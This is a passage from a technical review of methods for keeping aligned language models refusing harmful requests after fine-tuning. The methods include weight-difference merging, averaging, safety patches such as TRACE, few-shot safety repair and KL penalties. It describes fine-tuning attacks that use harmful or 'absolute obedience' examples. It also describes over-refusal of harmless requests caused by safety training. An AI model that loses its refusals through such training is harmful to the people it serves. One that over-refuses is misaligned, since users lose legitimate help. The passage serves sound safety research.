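The methods also stop being equivalent when someone scales the added part. At half strength, Chat Vector gives 1.10 + 0.15 = 1.25, which keeps all of the task training and half of the alignment. Shadow-FT gives 1.30 + 0.05 = 1.35, which keeps all of the alignment and half of the task training. A firm worried about refusal would presumably prefer to weaken the task training. Shadow-FT also takes less storage when the training uses LoRA, because the added part is a small adapter. The firm can train the adapter on the base model, attach it to the aligned model and then delete the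 base model.

Wu and colleagues argue that the base model learns better than the aligned one. When they trained both versions of Qwen3-8B on the same data, the aligned version started with a loss 22.6% higher and a gradient 3.25 times as large. They also argue that weight changes from training the base model will transfer to the aligned one because the two have such similar weights. Their measure, the total absolute difference divided by the combined absolute size of both models' weights, is 0.016 for Llama-3.1-8B. Since the denominator includes both models, a typical weight differs by about 3% of its size. That small difference contains all of Llama's alignment training, so similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour.

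Shadow-FT modestly improved task performance. Qwen3-8B averaged 70.6 across 19 maths, code and knowledge benchmarks before fine-tuning, 69.2 after direct fine-tuning and 71.5 with Shadow-FT. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.8, 56.0 and 56.2, respectively. None of the benchmarks measures compliance with harmful requests.

### Why a sum can fail

Each training run finds its weight changes without the other run's changes in place. If alignment training and the firm's task both teach a model to answer questions directly and in full, adding the changes applies that lesson twice, and a weight of 1.40 may overshoot the right value.

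Changes to different weights can also interact. Let a be the alignment change, b the task change, and f some measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability of a refusal. For small changes,

**f(θ + a + b) ≈ f(θ + a) + f(θ + b) − f(θ) + aᵀHb**

where θ is the base model and H (the matrix of second derivatives of f) describes how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. If the last term is zero, the two effects simply add up. If it is large and negative, the combined model refuses less than either change would lead anyone to expect. Halving both changes divides this interaction by four, which is one reason to use RE-Adapt at half strength, but the model then gets only half of each change.

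Fleshman and Van Durme point out that the usual way to make two separately trained adapters compatible is to start them from the same random values. That isn't possible here because the developer has already finished the alignment training.

Fine-tuning the base model and adding the weight change to the aligned model doesn't guarantee that the aligned model will keep refusing harmful requests. If the task teaches the base model to begin every answer by complying, the weight change transfers that habit to the aligned model.

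### Using the aligned model as a guide

Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, try to make the task change more compatible before adding it. The aligned model first reads the training answers and assigns a probability q to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A LoRA adapter then trains on the base model with the loss

**Σ −q log p(token)**

where p is the probability from the model in training. Suppose that p is 0.5 for two tokens, but the aligned model gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Ordinary training counts a loss of 0.69 for each. GIFT counts 0.62 and 0.07, so the adapter learns little from wording that the aligned model finds unlikely. Finally, the adapter moves to the aligned model, as in Shadow-FT.

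Ruan and colleagues trained models on 2,000 maths solutions or 10,000 medical exam questions. They treat Shadow-FT and Chat Vector as one method. Each score is an average accuracy across five maths tests or three medical tests.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Llama-3.1-8B, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, no fine-tuning | 16.8 | 41.3 | 62.6 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 8.9 | 21.2 | 57.3 |
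| RE-Adapt | 10.3 | 37.5 | 63.1 |
| Shadow-FT | 18.0 | 38.0 | 65.1 |
| GIFT | 22.0 | 42.9 | 68.8 |

Plain addition made Qwen worse at maths than it was before fine-tuning. The loss was greater in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. Shadow-FT cut its score from 7.9 to 2.8, while GIFT raised it to 8.3. The guidance has to come from the aligned model. When the base model supplied the probabilities instead, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 41.0, slightly below its starting score. Direct fine-tuning looks especially bad here partly because the maths tests sampled answers with a lot of randomness, which Ruan and colleagues say magnifies the damage from direct fine-tuning.

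GIFT might also preserve refusal, since it gives less weight to training tokens that conflict with the aligned model's behaviour. The paper checked general behaviour with MMLU and IFEval, where GIFT matched or slightly beat the aligned models, but neither test involves harmful requests.

A good IFEval score is weak evidence that a model refuses harmful requests. A model can follow an instruction to write exactly 400 words even when the topic is how to rob a bank, and a model that has become more obedient may comply with more harmful requests. The Chat Vector results suggest that the full difference carries both instruction following and refusal, which is a reason to expect some refusal to return with Shadow-FT and GIFT as well. These task experiments don't measure how much refusal returns after training on a company's own task.

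### Averaging a model with its own descendant

The simplest method needs no base model. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned an aligned model in the ordinary way and then averaged the result with the model they had started from:

**θ_new = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_fine-tuned**

If direct fine-tuning moves the example weight from 1.30 to 1.38, averaging with λ = 0.5 gives 1.34. This is the same as keeping the aligned model and shrinking the change that fine-tuning made. LoRA makes this easier because the averaged model is W + λBA, so the firm only has to multiply its adapter by λ.

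Shrinking the weight change weakens everything the model learned in fine-tuning, so the method works only if refusal recovers faster than the new skill fades. Farn and colleagues found that refusal usually did recover faster. They trained LoRA adapters on harmless data for four tasks, with three runs each, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers to HEx-PHI requests. The table shows selected results for the aligned, fine-tuned and averaged models, in that order.

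| Model and task | Task score | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.3 → 67.8 → 69.2 | 1.2% → 12.4% → 6.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, medical advice | 0.524 → 0.571 → 0.574 | 1.2% → 38.9% → 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 71.6 → 74.2 → 75.3 | 1.2% → 11.7% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.2 → 65.9 → 67.0 | 9.1% → 17.9% → 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical advice | 0.527 → 0.575 → 0.572 | 9.1% → 12.4% → 11.1% |
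| Gemma-2-2B, code | 52.0 → 52.6 → 53.0 | 0% → 5.8% → 3.0% |

This is direct evidence that averaging can restore refusal after benign fine-tuning without any safety examples. The recovery is incomplete, since in every row the averaged model complies with more harmful requests than the aligned model. Averaging largely preserves the task scores, though the medical score only measures how closely an answer resembles a real doctor's reply. It also brought Llama's IFEval scores close to their original level. The tests didn't cover jailbreaks.

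The choice of λ deserves more attention than Farn and colleagues give it. They picked the value with the best task score on held-out data and measured safety afterwards. For Llama's medical model, that happened to cut harmful compliance to 4.1%. When they chose λ the same way for DARE and SLERP, two more elaborate methods of combining the same models, harmful compliance stayed at 23.4% and 24.3%, with almost the same task score. Perhaps choosing by task score led to a larger λ in those cases. A firm should measure refusals at each value of λ before choosing one, which takes more testing but no more training.

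*Soro* (2026) describes a Tajik chat model whose developers averaged weights to recover general abilities rather than refusals. The model worked best as a mixture of about 80% Tajik-trained weights and 20% weights from Google's aligned Gemma 3. Recovering refusals might have required a different mixture.

Thakkar and colleagues introduced MergeAlign in 2024 to apply averaging to existing specialist models. It interpolates between two weight differences, one between the specialist and its base model and the other between an aligned model and the same base. If the two shares add up to one, the base weights cancel, as they do in RE-Adapt at half strength. The method requires no new training, so it could suit a firm that bought its specialist. Unlike Farn and colleagues' method, it combines two models that were trained separately, so it carries the same risk of interactions as methods that add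 weight differences.

### Learning a safety patch

RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria proposed in 2024, gets its weight difference from a deliberately unsafe model. Someone fine-tunes the aligned model on harmful answers and subtracts the result from the original:

**safety vector = θ_aligned − θ_unsafe**

If harmful training moves the example weight from 1.30 to 1.36, the safety vector is −0.06. Adding it to the fine-tuned value of 1.38 gives 1.32. The method doesn't need the base model, but it does require collecting harmful answers, training a dangerous model and storing a vector as large as the aligned model. The same vector can then be used for every specialist model built on that aligned model.

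*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested RESTA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that no single strength suited every customer. As the strength increased, the share of safe answers from a model trained on harmful data rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but another customer's score for summarising conversations fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

Their own method, TRACE, trains the patch instead of obtaining it by subtraction. The patch is a LoRA adapter of rank 64, and its training alternates between two steps:

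1. With the adapter off, the model takes a training step on harmful answers and ordinary tasks, which makes it slightly less safe.
2. With the model frozen and the adapter on, the adapter learns to restore refusals while still doing the ordinary tasks.

Each round starts from the slightly more damaged model that the previous round produced, so the adapter trains on light damage first and heavy damage later. This progression seems essential. The share of safe answers reached 100% with the full method, compared with 16% for an adapter trained only on the undamaged model and 9% for one trained only on the final, most damaged model.

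Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes, and adding it to a customer's model took less than half a second. In one test, Li and colleagues trained Llama on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers. Afterwards, 12% of its answers to harmful requests were safe, and it solved 40% of the maths problems. RESTA at its standard strength raised these figures to 21% and 43%. TRACE raised the share of safe answers to 100% and left maths accuracy at 40%. TRACE's weakest result was for Qwen3.5-9B trained on database queries mixed with harmful answers. The share of safe answers rose from 4% to 94%, and task accuracy rose from 77% to 78%.

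The size of TRACE's gain depends on the judge. When models were trained on 500 purely harmful examples and left unrepaired, safety classifiers rated at most 10% of their answers as safe. But GPT-5.6 Luna, using the test's own scoring rules, counted 58% of the unrepaired models' answers as refusals. TRACE raised that figure to 96%, a large improvement but a much smaller one than the classifiers' ratings indicate.

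For the customers with harmless data, Li and colleagues measured only task scores, which TRACE changed by at most half a point. They didn't measure how much refusal those customers' models had lost or regained. A patch that repairs deliberate damage will probably repair milder, accidental damage too. Over-refusal is the greater worry because the adapter learned to give the same fixed refusal to every harmful prompt. Li and colleagues leave over-refusal to future work.

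### How many versions each method needs

All these methods leave the firm with one model to run. They differ in what the firm must have beforehand and what it must keep to repair the next model.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Vector, instruction residuals | Base and aligned | Base | One combined model |
| RE-Adapt | Base and aligned | Base | One combined model |
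| Shadow-FT | Base and aligned | Base | Aligned model with the task change added |
| GIFT | Base and aligned; the aligned model scores the data once | Base | Aligned model with the adapter added |
| MergeAlign | Base, aligned and a finished specialist | No training | One combined model |
| Averaging before and after tuning | Aligned | Aligned | One averaged model; full fine-tuning also needs the aligned copy for the averaging |
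| RESTA | Aligned, plus an unsafe copy trained once | Aligned | One repaired model, and a full-size safety vector for reuse |
| TRACE | Aligned, plus a copy to damage while the patch trains | Aligned | One repaired model, and a small patch for reuse |

Even the methods that need both a base and an aligned model don't need to train or run them together, so they avoid most of the expense of keeping both permanently. Their main limitation is that they require access to the base weights. Wu and colleagues note that a firm can't use Shadow-FT with models such as Qwen3-32B that have no public base version. The same is true of any method that subtracts base weights from aligned weights, including Safe LoRA, which uses the difference to filter a fine-tuning update.

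## How few safety examples are enough

A firm that has only the aligned model can use safety examples to preserve its refusal of harmful requests. Published estimates of how many it needs start at one, but other experiments found a thousand too few. Here, data efficiency means the smallest number of safety examples that keeps harmful compliance below a chosen level, while keeping the loss of task skill and the increase in over-refusal within chosen limits. The tutoring firm might ask for harmful compliance under 2%, a loss of at most one point in lesson quality, and at most three extra refusals per hundred harmless requests. Most experiments test a few sizes and report one that worked, so a smaller number might have worked too. Few of them check over-refusal.

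The number of safety examples the firm needs depends heavily on whether it mixes them into its task data or trains briefly on them alone after the task training.

### Mixing during training

If safety examples make up a share r of the training data, the model in effect minimises

**(1 − r) × task loss + r × safety loss**

With 500 safety examples and 20,000 task examples, the safety share r is about 2.4%, so a batch of 128 contains about three safety examples. Their influence on training grows as the model becomes less likely to refuse, because the loss on the refusals rises.

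In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues set the pattern for later work. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke an earlier model, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as instructions and write safe answers, and checked the answers by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these to 20,000 Alpaca examples. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large drop. General ability didn't suffer. A judge preferred the model's answers to an older OpenAI model's 30% of the time without safety examples, 34% with 500 and 33% with 2,000, which are differences within the noise.

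The safety examples increased over-refusal. With 2,000 of them, about 9% of the data, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests that look harmful. The wording of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide...") than models trained to refuse instructions. A firm should therefore write its safety examples in the forms its users are likely to use.

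Unlike those base models, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused harmful requests before Qi and colleagues mixed the same safety data into its fine-tuning. They also tested the data against two deliberate attacks. One used openly harmful examples, and the other used ten examples that teach the model to obey absolutely. The table shows compliance with harmful requests, with the number of safety examples in brackets.

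| Training data | No safety examples | Fewest | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 obedience examples | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |

With Alpaca, even the best result is far above the 5.5% that GPT-3.5 Turbo started with. Five hundred safety examples prevented a little under half of the damage, and doubling their number didn't help. Compliance rose from 19.7% to 22.1%, but that is eight more requests out of 330 and could easily be chance. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so 1,000 safety examples would be about 2% of the full collection. But a low share can't be the whole explanation, since compliance was still 23% when 100 safety examples were mixed with 100 harmful ones. Qi and colleagues think imitating refusals may be a weaker form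 of alignment than the reinforcement learning originally used on the model. They didn't measure how the safety examples affected the model's usefulness.

### Repair after training

In repair experiments from 2026, Guo and colleagues took Llama and Qwen models that had lost most of their refusals after full training on 100 Alpaca examples, and trained them on ten safety examples. Harmful compliance fell to 0%. For models trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples, they used 50 safety examples and again reached 0%. They report that 50 were sufficient, which leaves open whether 20 would have been.

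In most cases, the repair did little further harm to general ability. MMLU scores rose slightly in all eight models repaired after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. On the reading test BoolQ, however, one Llama model fell from 66.5 to 55.8 and one Qwen model from 78.6 to 65.5. Both had gone through the 10,000-example safety training and then full fine-tuning. Repair also doesn't restore general ability lost in task training. One repaired Llama model recovered its refusals but still scored only 28 on MMLU. The LoRA versions are a better guide for a firm. They kept MMLU scores of 64 to 73 after repair, and their BoolQ scores moved by less than a point.

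In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of examples to one. The example is the question "How can I bypass system security checks?", answered with a short refusal and advice to follow security guidelines. They trained each fine-tuned model on it for ten epochs, which took about a minute of computing time for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows some of their results on the HEx-PHI requests after harmless fine-tuning.

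| Model and task | Harmful compliance: aligned → fine-tuned → repaired | Task score: fine-tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 1.5% → 18.5% → 0% | 98.3 → 98.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 1.5% → 30.9% → 0% | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 12.1% → 14.5% → 9.1% | 80.9 → 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, summaries | 12.1% → 33.9% → 10.3% | 73.9 → 73.6 |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 23.6% → 45.2% → 18.5% | 62.4 → 62.4 |

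"Full recovery" in the paper means that the model answers harmful requests as often as the original aligned model did, or slightly less often. Mistral still answers nearly one in five after full recovery. For GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on database queries, the rate fell from 12.4% to 0%, but with ten safety examples, because OpenAI's service doesn't accept fewer.

Zhang and colleagues also had to search for the single example. From 256 candidates, they chose the one that would bring the model closest, in KL divergence, to the aligned model on harmful prompts while keeping it close to the fine-tuned model on task prompts. This search requires harmful prompts, task prompts and a copy of the aligned model, but a firm can probably skip it. On a Llama 2 model that had learned from 100 harmful examples and complied with 95.2% of requests, three refusals of vaguely worded requests ("How can I cause damage?")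 each reduced compliance to 0.3% or less. Refusals on specific topics were less reliable. One about counterfeiting reduced compliance to 0.6%, but one about ransomware reduced it only to 16.4%.

### The low-rank argument

Zhang and colleagues explain these results through the gradient of a safety example. For one weight matrix, the gradient g is a matrix of the same shape, and a standard method, singular value decomposition, splits it into simple pieces:

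**g = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …**

Each piece is a change in a single direction, and σ is its strength. The share of the gradient in the k strongest pieces is the sum of their squared strengths divided by the same sum over all pieces. If the strengths are 10, 3 and 1, the first piece holds 100/110, or about 91%, of the gradient. A gradient is approximately low-rank when a few pieces hold nearly all of it.

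The argument has three steps. First, safety gradients are concentrated. The 20 strongest pieces, out of thousands, hold 86% of the gradient in Llama 2 and 92% to 95% in three newer models. Second, the gradient of one general refusal overlaps with the average gradient of the whole safety set by 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap, so one refusal would push the weights in nearly the same direction as hundreds. Third, the direction is enough to restore refusals. Without any training, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the 20 strongest pieces, multiplied by a suitable constant, from the weights, and refusals returned.

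The first step is weaker than it looks, because much of the concentration may come from the example being short. In each matrix, every token of the example adds one piece of the form uvᵀ to the gradient, so a request and refusal totalling 40 tokens can add at most 40 pieces. The same limit applies to a maths problem of that length. The published figures cover only safety gradients, so there is no comparison to test whether gradients from refusals are more concentrated than those from other short examples.

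The overlap figure has a similar problem. It divides by the smaller of the two ranks, so if the average gradient of a large set covers most of the available directions, almost any single example will overlap strongly with it. Measuring the overlap for a harmless example would show whether this is happening.

The paper also proves that, if the loss has a favourable shape, the number of training steps needed depends on the effective rank of the problem, not the number of weights. That would explain why a 70-billion-parameter model needed no more epochs than a 7-billion-parameter one. But the theorem only covers how fast the training loss falls, and in a one-example repair that is the loss on a single example. It doesn't explain why learning to refuse one request about security checks should restore refusals about bombs and fraud.

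The third step is the most convincing, because it's an intervention with a measured effect. Another result also suggests that the repair reactivates something already in the model. In one test, the search picked an example from a public dataset in which the user says "Tell me something bad" and the assistant replies "I don't understand what you're asking for." Training on that example alone reduced Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance from 95.5% to 0%, even though it contains no refusal and nothing about what is harmful. This fits the view that fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm intact, but it would also fit a model that had become evasive in general.

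### Why one experiment needs one example and another a thousand

Order explains much of the difference, because whatever the model learns last has a large advantage. Guo and colleagues' models give the clearest comparison, although they weren't designed as one. One version of Llama was trained on 256 safety examples and then on 100 Alpaca examples, and it complied with 85.7% of harmful requests. Training on ten safety examples after the same Alpaca training brought compliance to zero. During repair, every update trains only refusal, whereas in a mixture the task examples keep pushing against refusal until training ends.

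Zhang and colleagues' comparison of methods supports this. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries, which raised harmful compliance from 0% to 15.4%. Lisa, an earlier method that adds safety data during fine-tuning, reduced it only to 12.0%, while training on one safety example after fine-tuning reduced it to 0%. They ran Lisa themselves, so it may not have had its best settings.

The number of examples also doesn't determine the number of updates. One example repeated for ten epochs gives ten updates. Guo and colleagues list a batch size of 8 and five epochs for their repair training, so ten examples make two batches per epoch and also give ten updates. Repair with one example is therefore less extreme than it sounds, because it takes about as many updates as repair with ten.

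All three papers used the HEx-PHI requests, so the choice of test can't explain the gap. The judges differed, but Qi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it got the worst possible score, so a stricter judge would have made their mixing results look even worse. The choice of judge does matter for smaller differences. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a search for refusal phrases with Llama Guard on about 91,000 answers to harmful requests. The two disagreed on roughly one answer in ten, and in 92% of those cases the answer was safe but contained no recognisable refusal. The same paper found that Mistral explicitly refused only 16% to 18% of AdvBench requests before any fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues' classifier judged about three quarters of that model's answers to HEx-PHI harmless. Repairing a model with a stock refusal teaches it the phrases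 that a keyword search looks for, so such a search will overstate how well the repair worked.

Safety examples have the advantage of coming last only until the next round of fine-tuning, which can undo the repair just as the first round undid the original alignment. If the tutoring firm updates its tutor every month, it has to repair and retest it every month. Using only ten examples makes the training very quick, but it doesn't reduce the testing.

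### The missing measurement

Guo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Fang, Zhou and Chen (in *GR-SAP*) reported the most striking results of the 2026 repair and mixing papers, but none of them tested over-refusal with a set such as XSTest. Their low rates of harmful compliance could therefore partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. A model that refused every request couldn't score 98 at writing database queries, but a tutor with high task scores could still refuse to discuss the chemistry of explosives or the history of poisoning.

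The evidence suggests some over-refusal. The repaired Llama complied less often than the original aligned model. Zhang and colleagues found that task scores fell when they used more safety examples, and that the model began to refuse harmless requests when they subtracted too much of the safety gradient. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) includes a control experiment in which the training answers were refusals, with only one distinct refusal in one version and 154 in another. The paper draws no conclusion from it, because a model that refuses indiscriminately satisfies every safety measure reported. It recommends repeating the experiment with as many different refusals as there are different answers in the comparison.

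The obvious remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers. General instruction data aren't enough. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies words, such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", that a model comes to associate with refusal because they appear in harmful training requests. All three are ordinary words in database work. Models trained on safety examples and Alpaca refused many harmless requests. When the researchers replaced Alpaca with harmless requests built around the trigger words, over-refusal was much lower and the models still became safer.

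*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gets such examples from the model itself. It takes harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framing, and samples four answers to each. If at least one isn't a refusal, it becomes the training answer. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts yielded a usable answer. The method discards the other 9%, which the model refused all four times and on which over-refusal is most persistent. A firm could write answers to those prompts by hand.

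### Letting the model write its own safety data

Since the original alignment data are rarely available for mixing, Fang and colleagues get the model to generate a substitute:

1. They tell the aligned model that it once refused a request on some topic, such as theft or privacy, and ask it to repeat the request. They also write the first words of its reply, so that it continues with a request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics.
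2. They discard requests that are very predictable or very garbled, near-duplicates, and requests that have strayed from the topic.
3. The model answers the remaining requests. WildGuard, a safety classifier, flags the unsafe answers, and the model then sees each of those requests again with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse. The refusal replaces the original answer.
4. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data, which means about 700 to 1,000 safety examples. Where possible, half of them are cases the model first got wrong.

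Generating and cleaning the data takes about 13 minutes on one H100 processor, and the firm can reuse the data for every task. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers on four sets of requests. In the last three columns, the average also covers five tasks, including maths and medical questions. Aegis is a publicly available safety dataset.

| Model | Aligned | Task data only | With Aegis | With GR-SAP |
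|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.60% | 0.95% | 2.53% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 3.62% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.39% | 16.41% | 11.78% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25% | 45.54% | 12.81% | 13.68% |

All four models ended up safer than before fine-tuning. Task accuracy usually fell by less than a point, though Mistral lost about nine points on a pronoun test, where results varied widely between runs, and four on medical questions. But a bad set of safety examples can be much worse than none. Mixing in BeaverTails, another public dataset, raised Llama's unsafe answers to 31.6%, even though Fang and colleagues had kept only the answers labelled safe.

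Fang and colleagues justify the method by splitting the difference between the original data and the substitute into two parts:

**KL(original ‖ substitute) = KL(original requests ‖ generated requests) + average KL(original answers ‖ model's answers)**

They argue that both parts are small, and that the second is small because the model learned its answers from the original data. Of the four models, only OLMo 2 has public alignment data, and its substitute data were more similar to the original than three public datasets were. The substitute also protected the model about as well as the original data did, with 0.50% unsafe answers compared with 0.60%.

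For Llama, however, mixing in the model's own uncorrected answers did little, giving 5.91% unsafe answers compared with 6.28% without any safety data. When Fang and colleagues removed the unsafe answers from the mix, the rate was 4.99%, and when they replaced them with refusals, it was 0.58%. Most of the gain therefore comes from teaching Llama to refuse requests it used to answer, which is new alignment training rather than preservation. They also used WildGuard both to identify the answers that needed correcting and to evaluate the final models, which probably makes the result look better.

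This is also why the lack of an over-refusal test matters so much here. Llama originally answered a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel, among others. Fang and colleagues present this as a safety failure, but many users would think it wrong to refuse.

Adding more safety examples can make a model less safe. When their share of the maths training data increased from 10% to 30%, Llama's rate of unsafe answers to disguised requests rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the extra data. Another possibility is that most of the extra examples taught the model nothing new, because fewer than a tenth of the generated answers were unsafe and the corrected cases ran short.

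### Choosing the examples

Safety examples can cost money to write or check, so it is useful to know which ones help most. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus small selections from the safety data released by Bianchi and colleagues. They first sorted the safety examples by behaviour, because the data includes harmless requests and safe answers that aren't refusals. When they added 50 examples of one kind at a time, refusals of harmful requests helped most. They then labelled those refusals by type of harm and took equal numbers from each type.

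On a harm scale from 0 to 4, the model scored 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones, and 1.19 with 150 chosen ones. On a second benchmark, with disguised requests, harmful compliance was 27.4% with the random examples and 20.4% with the chosen ones. With 500 examples, the harm scores were nearly equal, at 0.64 for random and 0.61 for chosen. Interpolation between the random results puts 150 chosen examples as about as effective as 205 random ones. That is a worthwhile saving for someone paying experts to write refusals, but it leaves most of the gap between mixing and repair.

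The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more data. The 0.05% seems to be an error, because the 41% matches a run with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000. Pham and colleagues also measured over-refusal on XSTest, and like Bianchi and colleagues they found that adding too many safety examples made the model reject harmless requests.

### Removing task examples instead

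A firm can also go without safety examples and drop the task examples that do the most damage. The rankings by He and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues could identify these, but both need harmful answers for comparison. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, select task examples by gradient size, without harmful answers. They discard examples with an unusually high or low loss from each batch, compute the gradient for the rest, and train on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median in size.

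The first experiment compared ways of choosing 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples for training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 3.2% of harmful requests before training, 15.1% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 9.8% after training on a random selection, and 4.9% after training on those with gradients near the median. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 2.1%, 18.4%, 12.7% and 5.8%, in the same order. In later tests on a sequence of tasks, training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved refusal even better, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

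Bach and colleagues report that filtering out examples with large gradients worked better than capping the size of the gradients. This suggests that the choice of examples matters in itself, and that the filter doesn't help only by making the updates smaller. Many of the examples with large gradients called for very short answers, such as a category label, where the aligned model would have written a paragraph. Training on these examples also moved Llama's output probabilities further from the aligned model's and closer to the base model's.

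A varied collection like Dolly has plenty of examples to train on besides short answers, but a company's own data may consist entirely of them. The filter would still keep a fifth of each batch, because it compares examples only with one another, and all the examples it keeps could be the kind that does the damage.

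## Training recipes that leave refusal undisturbed

If all of a company's examples weaken refusal, filtering them won't help. The company can instead keep its examples and change how the model learns from them, by adding a penalty to the loss or editing the training text. Most of these recipes need no safety examples.

### A penalty on every token

The most general recipe is the KL penalty against a reference model, which adds β times the divergence to the task loss at each token of the company's own answers. The penalty makes no distinction between a useful change and a harmful one, and it resists unfamiliar tasks most. Take a token that the task data always call for, and let q be the probability that the aligned model gives it. The total loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model's probability p satisfies

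**log[p / (1 − p)] = log[q / (1 − q)] + 1 / (βp)**

At β = 0.5, a token with q = 0.5 ends up at p = 0.90, but a token with q = 0.001 reaches only p = 0.32, however long training lasts.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found this problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained the model on algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. With ordinary LoRA training, it got 30% to 38% of the answers right. With a penalty of β = 0.1, it got at most 1% right, no better than before training. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on normal algebra or on questions about Faroese texts, where the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. They consider the added training overhead negligible.

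Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured how much alignment the penalty preserves. They fully fine-tuned chat models on maths and programming and tracked 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness and flattery. In two 3-billion-parameter models, scores moved on average by 4.7 percentage points without a penalty, 3.8 at β = 0.1 and 2.3 at β = 0.5. About half of the changes from ordinary fine-tuning were improvements, and the penalty tended to undo those too.

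A stronger penalty can also greatly reduce task skill. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes models that pick up unwanted traits from another model's answers. Raising the penalty strength from 0.5 to 5 cut misaligned answers from 26.3% to 3.6%, but task accuracy fell from 99.2% to 87.6%. A narrower penalty, which applied only when the model drifted too far along one internal direction, cut misaligned answers to 6.5% and left accuracy at 99.9%. The experiment wasn't about refusal, but it's a good reason to try narrower penalties there.

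### Guarding the first five tokens

If alignment is shallow, the penalty can concentrate on the opening of the answer. Qi and colleagues designed a loss that does this. Let pₜ and qₜ be the probabilities that the fine-tuned and aligned models give to token t of a training answer. The loss is

**Σ −(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log[pₜ / qₜ])**

summed over the tokens, where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The effect on training is simpler than the formula. Each token's ordinary gradient gets multiplied by

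**wₜ = 2 / (1 + (pₜ / qₜ)^βₜ)**

When training starts, the model gives each token the same probability as the aligned model does, so the weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, its weight shrinks. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

Suppose the third token of a training answer had a probability of 0.02 in the aligned model and has since risen to 0.10. The ratio is 5, so the weight is 2 / (1 + 5²), or about 0.077. The ordinary gradient on this token's score is 1 − 0.10 = 0.9, and the constrained one is 0.9 × 0.077, or about 0.07. If a training step adds the gradient to this token's score and leaves the other scores unchanged, ordinary training raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.21, while the constrained loss raises it only to 0.106.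 For a later token with the same probabilities, where βₜ is 0.1, the weight would be 0.92 and the probability would rise to 0.20.

The method needs no safety examples. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on conversation summaries, the penalty held harmful compliance to 3.2% and lowered the summary score only from 51.7 to 50.1. On database queries, it cut harmful compliance from 15.4% to 3.2%, while the task score fell from 99.1 to 98.5. The trade-off was worse for maths. Ordinary training had raised harmful compliance only to 3.3%, so the penalty could prevent very little. It reduced harmful compliance to 2.0% but lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%, losing about a quarter of the improvement from training.

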